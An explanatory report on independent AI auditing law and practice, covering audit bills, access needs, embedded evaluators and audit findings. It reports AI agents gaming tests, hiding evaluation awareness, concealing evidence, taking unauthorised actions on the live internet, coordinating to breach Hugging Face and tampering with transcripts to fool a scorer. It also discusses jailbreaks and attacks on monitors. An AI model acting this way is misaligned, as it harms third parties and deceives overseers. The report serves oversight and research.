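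SB 813 doesn't require any company to hire an auditor, designated or not. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". Companies might still take part because an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system, although it doesn't settle the case. The value of that evidence depends on the standards, which will be hard to write. CDT warns that assessors still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they want to measure. The agency may find it easier to set criteria for independence than for methods.

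AB 1405 is stricter. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An outside review of whether a developer had followed its SB 53 framework would seem to count, so organisations like METR might have to register before doing one. The law defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party, so it probably exempts academics who test a public chatbot on their own initiative and users who post its mistakes online.

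To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, its certifications, a description of up to 500 words and a written procedure, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Unlike an accountant seeking a licence, it does not have to pass an exam, and the state must say publicly that registration is not an endorsement. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem, and members of the public can report misconduct.

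The more useful part of AB 1405 may be its rules for audit reports. A registered auditor must list anything in scope that it did not assess, and any material gaps in its evidence or access. It must also keep the documents behind its results for at least ten years. However, the auditor only has to give the report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require the company to publish it. Licensed accountants can meet many of these requirements by following their own professional standards instead.

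Virginia's HB 797 only directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law. Transparency Coalition, which gave lawmakers input on the Illinois bill and testified on the California ones, expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models with "systemic risk", but does not require outside evaluators. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue. The safety and security chapter of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) does require outside evaluators, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act.

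Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. The code makes two exceptions. A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. It can also do so if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is reasonable while there are few qualified evaluators, but a company might also find nobody because it offered unattractive terms.

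The evaluators' reports go to the European Commission's AI Office as part of a longer report on the model, and the public may get only a summary. The code has more legal weight than an ordinary pledge because the Act behind it is binding. The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began in August 2026. A company that refuses to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, must still comply with the Act but can choose another way to show that it does.

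### The White House accord

Meta did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, along with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. The two-page accord, as described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
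- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the company's teams and from the auditors.

The accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for Fortune, Desai (2026) complained that the accord also does not define who is qualified to assess the companies or what independence requires. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells this kind of assessment and would gain from stricter rules, but the criticism seems right.

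In December, the six companies accepted dates for the first time. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists three commitments for 31 December 2026: form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan's list names SpaceX in place of xAI.

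Companies have to hire their auditors a month before settling the minimum standards that the auditors would presumably check. This order could help if auditors get to criticise weak standards early, but they might also agree to a job before the company has written the criteria. The companies have set no date for finishing the audits, so one could keep its December promise just by signing a contract.

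The accord is also unlikely to replace the Illinois audits, because it is voluntary and has no reporting rules. SB 315 lets developers comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if it has substantially equivalent requirements, including independent audits.

### Federal orders and bills

A June 2026 executive order deals with government access to models and does not require audits. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), it encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release. The period was 90 days in earlier drafts. In a September coalition letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Trump to publish the voluntary framework behind the order and objected to a confidential process. Without the framework,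 outsiders can't tell what a government review covered.

Congress has not passed a law requiring audits of frontier models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audits could continue.

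### New York City's hiring-tool audits

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how an audit requirement can fail in practice. Since July 2023, employers in the city have needed a recent independent bias audit before using certain automated tools to screen candidates for hiring or promotion. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool's use. The law covers many kinds of software, not only language models.

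The audit mostly consists of calculating impact ratios. An impact ratio is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool advances 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. In US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no passing score and doesn't require employers to stop using a tool that scores badly.

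Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 of them, under 5 percent, and notices from 13. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool doesn't count.

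Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been mostly fair by this measure, but employers with worse results could also have stopped using their tools or decided that the law did not apply to them. Readers therefore can't assume that hiring tools in general would do as well.

The city did little to check compliance. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, although job applicants often have no way of knowing that software rejected them. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller reported that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department.

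Illinois's audit law defines large developers by computing power and revenue, which leaves them less room to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. Its penalties are also higher than New York City's, which range from $500 to $1,500 per violation. But only the Illinois Attorney General can sue over a missing or inadequate audit, so enforcement depends on one office's willingness to check.

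## How much access does an auditor need?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access (inputs and outputs only) isn't enough for a rigorous audit. At the time, outside auditors of the leading closed models mostly had only black-box access, as far as was publicly known.

An auditor who can only question a model may miss failures, because the model accepts far more prompts than anyone could try. The auditor has to guess which prompts matter, and can find failures this way but can't rule them out. For example, a model might have a backdoor, a hidden trigger such as an odd phrase that makes it misbehave. An auditor who never types the phrase will see a normal model. A company that knows the test questions can also fix its model's answers to them and leave the underlying flaw in place. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't help much, because language models' explanations often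 don't match how they reached their answers.

### What more access makes possible

An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. The auditor can use these gradients to search for prompts that make the model fail, instead of relying mostly on trial and error. This is harder with text than with images, because a word can't change by a tiny amount the way a pixel can, but researchers have found ways around this. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a person typing questions would be very unlikely to find them.

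Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running this kind of search on an openly available model and trying the results on the closed ones. This slightly weakens the case for access to the weights, since an auditor without them can use the same method. But an attack that works on the open model may fail on a closed one, and the auditor then can't tell whether the closed model is safer or the attack just didn't transfer.

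An auditor can't tell from refusals alone whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or has been trained not to reveal it. Fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further, lets an auditor look for abilities that the developer has suppressed. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers undid almost all of a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on a small number of harmful examples.

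Other tools help auditors interpret the model's internal activity. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare the answers it gives to users who say they are liberal with those it gives to users who say they are conservative. White-box access also lets the auditor check whether a classifier can use the model's internal activity to distinguish the two groups. If it can't, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot won't pander in this way, although a better classifier might still find a difference. Casper and colleagues admit that these tools are imperfect.

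Some problems are easier to find in the training data than in the model. Researchers who searched widely used datasets found hateful content and child abuse material that others had overlooked. Records of the company's own tests also help, because they let an auditor focus on what the company didn't test.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the necessary minimum. Such access provides direct evidence about the system under audit, works whatever is inside the model, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument that black-box access is not enough. But the advantage of direct evidence has weakened since 2024. Test outputs show how a model behaves in use only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model that recognises a test could appear harmless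 and then act differently in use, and concludes that evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access.

### What companies could lose

Companies object that access could expose their trade secrets and private or sensitive data. A leaked model could also help criminals, so the objection isn't only about profit. Google went further when it lobbied the European Union over the draft AI Act in 2021. It claimed that there would always be better ways, such as input/output auditing, to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

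Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to limit leaks. An auditor could develop programs, perhaps on a mock version of the model, and send them to run on the company's computers without being able to copy the weights. Designing such a system is an unsolved problem, because some internal measurements would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Auditors who need full access could work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. Confidentiality contracts would cover what the auditors remember, as they do in finance. They add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly try to recruit researchers from one another.

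The best protection depends on the kind of secret. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) separates information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that someone could pass on in a few sentences, such as a new algorithm. A company can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much leaves them. These controls can't stop an auditor from remembering an algorithm and describing it to others, so the company has to rely on a non-disclosure agreement.

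Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that an auditor may need to hide its test questions from the developer. Otherwise the developer could train the model on them, and a good score would mean little. Running the tests on the developer's computers helps protect the model's weights, but it can make the questions harder to keep secret.

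*Evaluation Awareness*, from the US think tank IAPS, reports that Apollo Research, METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lack both the time and the model access they need for rigorous tests.

### Looking for a planted goal

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether access matters to auditors. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting errors in the programs that score a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. The three teams that had the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model queries, did not. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) cite this contrast in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* as evidence that access matters.

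The study is good evidence that auditors with enough access can find a goal they weren't told about, but weaker evidence about how much access they need. Only one team lacked the weights and training data, and that team may have differed from the others in other ways. Because it lacked both, the comparison also can't show how much each one helped.

Later tests of lie detectors suggest a smaller advantage. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2026) found that detectors with white-box access only weakly outperformed black-box ones. Kretschmar and colleagues (2026) collected lies and honest replies from several open models for a test, *Liars' Bench*. Existing detectors consistently failed on some kinds of lie, especially when the lie couldn't be identified from the transcript alone. But these studies tested single detectors, whereas a team of auditors can combine methods and investigate anything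 odd.

### Swapping access for queries or computing power

Goyal and colleagues asked how much access, data and computing power an auditor needs, and whether more of one can make up for less of another. They used a small neural network, called a probe, as a stand-in for the auditor. The probe takes in what the auditor can see of a target model and outputs a verdict.

The researchers varied the number of queries, the size of the probe and how far the probe's access extended into the target model. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the output. At the next level, it received the raw score behind a prediction or the probabilities behind a reply's words. It then received data from the hidden layers, which are the processing steps between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output. The researchers ran every combination 64 times with different random choices.

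| | Estimating a fairness gap | Detecting manipulated answers | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each classifier | Between 100 and 3,000 for each language model |
| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
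| Most useful resource | Queries and probe size | Access | Access, mostly to one hidden layer |

**Fairness.** The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = | E[f(x) | a = 1] − E[f(x) | a = 0] |

Here x is a person's data, f(x) is the model's prediction, a marks which of the two groups the person belongs to, and E is the average over that group. If a hiring tool advances 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the gap is 0.10.

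Each model has only one gap, so training the probe required many models. Goyal and colleagues trained the 1,650 classifiers on synthetic data, rewarding or penalising the gap to produce a wide range of gaps. They used 1,155 classifiers to train the probe, 242 to tune it and 253 to test it.

More access reduced the probe's average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 as long as the probe had at least about 10,000 parameters. For the hiring tool, an error of 0.10 would be as large as the gap itself. Access probably helped so little because the gap is defined by the outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough outputs. New York City's hiring audits also compare outcomes between groups, so those auditors may not need to look inside the software either.

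A company could manipulate an audit by returning the tool's rating of a different candidate from the one the auditor asked about. The auditor would then have to decide whether the rating is for the right candidate. In the experiment, the substitute was the most similar case for which the classifier gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With only the prediction, the probe scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the raw score raised AUROC by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by 0.06, and the first hidden layer by 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped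 little.

This is the clearest case for inside access, because an auditor can't make up for the lack of it by asking more questions. It also fits the AALs, in which only an auditor with very deep access can rule out deception by the company. But the average score with full access was only about 0.69, and the company in this experiment did not try to fake the internal activity as well. Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than faking an answer, but a determined company might try.

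In the third task, each language model was told either to be truthful or to deceive, then judged whether statements were true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe had access to the question and the reply but not the instruction.

Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probe's AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer raised it by 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, the probe scored 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, it scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035.

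Full access helped more with one language model than the other. Using only the reply text, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral's model. A legal access requirement based on tests of Gemma might therefore be too low for Mistral's model.

### Reading a level curve

Goyal and colleagues plotted their results as level curves, each of which joins combinations of resources that give an equally good audit. If a curve runs from high access and few queries to low access and many queries, the auditor can make up for less access with more queries, or the reverse. If it runs parallel to the axis for probe size, a larger probe doesn't improve the audit.

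In the lie test, giving auditors with 100 transcripts access to a hidden layer improved accuracy slightly more than giving them 2,900 extra transcripts did. A company that refuses to reveal its model's internal activity could therefore offer auditors more queries instead, which would recover much of the lost accuracy but usually not all. Auditors looking for manipulated answers would still be guessing even with unlimited queries. Goyal and colleagues conclude that audit rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose, which seems more useful than a general demand for white-box access.

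### Why a real audit may go differently

The numbers come from controlled experiments in which the researchers knew which replies were lies and could train their probe on labelled examples. An auditor shouldn't expect to match them, because auditors often don't know what kind of lie to look for.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC was 0.99 for the kind of lie the probe was trained on and 0.67 for other kinds. In one test, where a model under pressure gave a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, about the level of chance.

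Giving the probe more data or access sometimes lowered its score. When it could see hidden layers, extra transcripts lowered its average score on new kinds of lie by about 0.02. Seeing hidden layers also lowered its score in the test of lies under pressure. The probe may have learned to detect signs of an instruction to lie, which would be useless if a model lied for some other reason. Larger probes did slightly better on new kinds of lie.

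The level curves also overestimate what an auditor can expect from a given probe, because they show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, and an auditor usually has no answer key to identify that run. But a different method might do better with the same resources, so the curves don't set an upper limit on what auditors can achieve.

The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five input features, and none of the tasks covered access to weights, training data, documents or staff. The study therefore doesn't show how much of this access an auditor needs, though such access is much of what companies have begun to offer.

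### What evaluators inside companies can see

METR's team at Anthropic has company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

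Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It is working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan for evaluators from several organisations to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of the company's research that AI does.

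OpenAI offers narrower access under agreements it signed with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on the assessment, evaluators get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training).

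METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, the company's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers or actions. METR can choose what to investigate within that run. Goodfire will study the internal activity of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. That sounds more like technical help than an audit, although Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns.

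OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of that pledge. This seems right, since an employee would not normally be limited to selected models and one training run.

For METR's study of AI agents in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read the models' chains of thought. METR discloses that any of the four companies could have withdrawn partway through for any reason. A company with an embarrassing result could therefore have left, although all four stayed.

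### Testing before the model is finished

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A company may use a model internally long before customers see it, and a misaligned model could do harm inside the company, for example by trying to corrupt its successor. The paper's main example, the breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, arose much earlier in development. Testing the final model also wouldn't show whether the company's monitors cover every place where it uses the model.

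Apollo Research also argues that a scheming model could escape detection if it was good at choosing when to misbehave and if people couldn't understand its reasoning well enough to predict its behaviour. A partly trained version might lack one of these defences. Later training could then hide the warning signs without removing the goal behind them, so an auditor who tested only the final model would find nothing.

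Apollo Research therefore wants outsiders to assess the whole training run, starting with the least sensitive access:

- **Checkpoint tests.** Evaluators test saved versions of the model from different points in training. The company can run the tests itself and return the results, or let the evaluators query the checkpoints directly, so that they can follow up on anything suspicious.
- **Data inspections.** Evaluators look at the examples, tasks and rewards that shaped the model. They might find that training repeatedly rewarded it for scheming, which a checkpoint test can't show.
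- **Process reviews.** The company records what it saw go wrong during training and how it responded. Evaluators could then see whether it kept retraining the model whenever its reasoning looked bad, which can hide a problem instead of fixing it.

Apollo Research considers process reviews much less sensitive than data inspections. It suggests limiting what a company reveals in an inspection by starting with an old training run, or with only the data used between two checkpoints that behave very differently. Most of this work could be done during training, so it would not have to delay a release.

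The argument is plausible but unproven. Apollo Research says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and nobody has yet caught a model developing it in ordinary use, so the method can't be tested on a real case. Apollo also plans to conduct these assessments itself, which gives it an interest in companies adopting them. Still, checkpoint tests that the company runs itself are a reasonable place to start, because they would cost little and disclose little to outsiders.

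### Access to people

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks the debate gives documents too much weight. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, he told Krywko that auditors "need access to people, primarily," and that an auditor with a million documents can do no more than one with nothing.

METR's reviews of Anthropic support part of this. The company corrected its account of its training only after METR asked for details, but METR learned about the changed survey answers from a document. Chiodo is probably right that auditors need staff to tell them which documents matter, but staff can be mistaken, so auditors also need records to check what they say.

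Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Evaluators can therefore learn from a conversation where to look, but they may need access to the underlying data before they can report what they found.

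Working closely with staff could also make evaluators less impartial, and it requires evaluators with the right skills. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it can't audit work that none of its members understands. By that standard, six people would struggle to audit a whole AI company even with full access.

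## What have auditors with inside access found?

The most serious finding so far concerns a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks, joined the attack. Three outside investigators worked out much of what the agents had done, but could answer only the questions they had agreed on with OpenAI. Other audits have found that some models cheat on tests and that experts can break some safeguards. Companies seldom publicly document how they responded to such findings.

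### Dangerous capabilities

Governments now test many models before release. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give unreleased models to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements and had recently renegotiated them. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then. All five companies take part voluntarily.

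CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download one. Testers can also inspect the model's weights, but they can't see its training data or question the developer's staff. In April 2026, CAISI tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro on a set of benchmarks and found that it was about eight months behind the best models. It could still be dangerous, since the best models of eight months earlier may already have had some dangerous abilities.

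METR had closer access when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about key safety claims.

METR tries to measure a model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time. The length of a task is the time a person would need for it. The test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the result depended mostly on how METR counted the cheating:

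| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR (2026) considered none of these figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI abilities to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, could not fully automate AI research, and fell below the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. The conclusion is plausible, but it rests partly on scores that OpenAI supplied, because METR's own test had failed.

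### Weak safeguards

A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, employs experts to look for jailbreaks. AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

AISI also found that the strength of safeguards varies from model to model. For certain kinds of malicious request, it found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. If the weaker model took an expert 15 minutes, the stronger one would take ten hours. Many people who want to misuse a model would give up long before then, although a determined group might not. Because of this variation, an auditor can't assume that a new model is well protected just because another recent one was.

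Companies also need safeguards against their own models. An employee of METR and an employee of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for detecting misbehaviour by its models. METR says the results included several new vulnerabilities.

### Deception and hidden goals

Auditors, often with the company's help, have found models being deceptive in ways that don't amount to having a hidden long-term goal. METR's June review of GPT-5.6 Sol focused on the model's abilities, so much of its evidence about deception came from incidents that OpenAI had noticed and shared. In some of these incidents, the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

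METR found these incidents partly reassuring. It argued that if OpenAI could catch the model cheating and covering it up, the company would probably also catch worse behaviour, such as systematically seeking power or only pretending to share its developer's aims. The argument holds only if the worse behaviour is no better hidden than the cheating.

METR recognised this weakness. It warned that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to evade detection. An auditor would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell an improved model from a stealthier one, and METR said a traditional pre-release test can't provide that access.

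Apollo Research, which also had early access, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI acknowledged in its system card, a published report on the model's tests and risks, that the model might have noticed the tests without saying so.

### Cheating on tasks

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reveal the hidden tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

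AISI found that all five models it examined cheated on cybersecurity tasks without being prompted to. The Decoder reports rates of 14.1 percent of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 out of 475), 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI saw no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate in METR's tests but not in AISI's. The tasks were different, and METR warns that the wording of instructions can also change the rate. A cheating rate is therefore specific to the test rather than a fixed trait of the model.

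OpenAI reported the problem openly. According to Transformer, it had the new model respond to samples of real past conversations. About once in every 400 coding tasks taken from OpenAI's own employees, the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as making up research results or uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. OpenAI blamed overeagerness and too loose a reading of instructions, and advised users to supervise the model's coding, especially on long tasks. Transformer objected that people use agents to avoid supervising the work, and that inexperienced users wouldn't notice a mistake until it had done damage. The criticism seems fair, since the safeguard relies on customers to do the supervising.

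AISI discovered a more serious kind of rule-breaking by accident. In 2026 it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol with its filters against cyber misuse turned off. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. These were AISI's own tests, so auditors who work with powerful agents evidently need strong containment too.

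### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack began with a test called ExploitGym. Each agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets can't be broken into that way. They didn't intend this, but it is often hard to know in advance whether a weakness is usable.

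OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents in a shared internal service. On the evening of 8 July, one of them set up a message board there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

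Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they expected the automated scorer to read the transcripts of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They therefore spent most of their effort trying to fool this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

The agents organised this work on a large scale. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to that agent. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the others useful information. Others pressured agents to volunteer, especially those with little of their budget left.

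The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online, and the next day agents got into the company's servers. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90 percent of the 533 that had already been on the message board for at least four hours. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator-level control of part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

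In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the investigators said that the agents already had the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Press accounts had often described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test, but hiding the answer key better would not have removed the main reason for it.

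The agents also tampered with their transcripts. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent of those examined, the command shown was not the one the agent had actually run. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious trials of the method. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering, and whenever they gave a reason, it was to deceive the automated scorer, not people. But auditors rely on the same transcripts, so the tampering can mislead them too.

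### How the investigators worked

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They were due to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August.

The extra visits improved the evidence considerably. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI found with a simple search for agents that used the message board, though some were duplicates. In total they examined about 1,300.

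To check whether the set was complete, they then picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they could see a bit over 90 percent of that activity. Any auditor who depends on the company for data could use a check like this.

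The investigators couldn't experiment on the unreleased research model that ran about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and closed it even to its own researchers. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could request data, and they spoke in some depth with nine researchers.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The model made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time. It missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and it once made up differences between two sets of transcripts. Its analysis also tended to reflect the point of view of the agent it was reading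 about. When one agent submitted harmful code under an innocent description, the analysis didn't make clear that this was malicious.

GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, so it was partly reviewing the conduct of copies of itself. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught any. The basic facts, such as the size of the message board and the number of agents on it, are probably more reliable than the accounts of why particular agents acted as they did.

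### The dispute over the terms

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did they have?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate?
- Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question to be included. The investigation left out three topics from a list of questions METR had earlier published for investigations of this kind: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach, and the company's own investigation and repairs.

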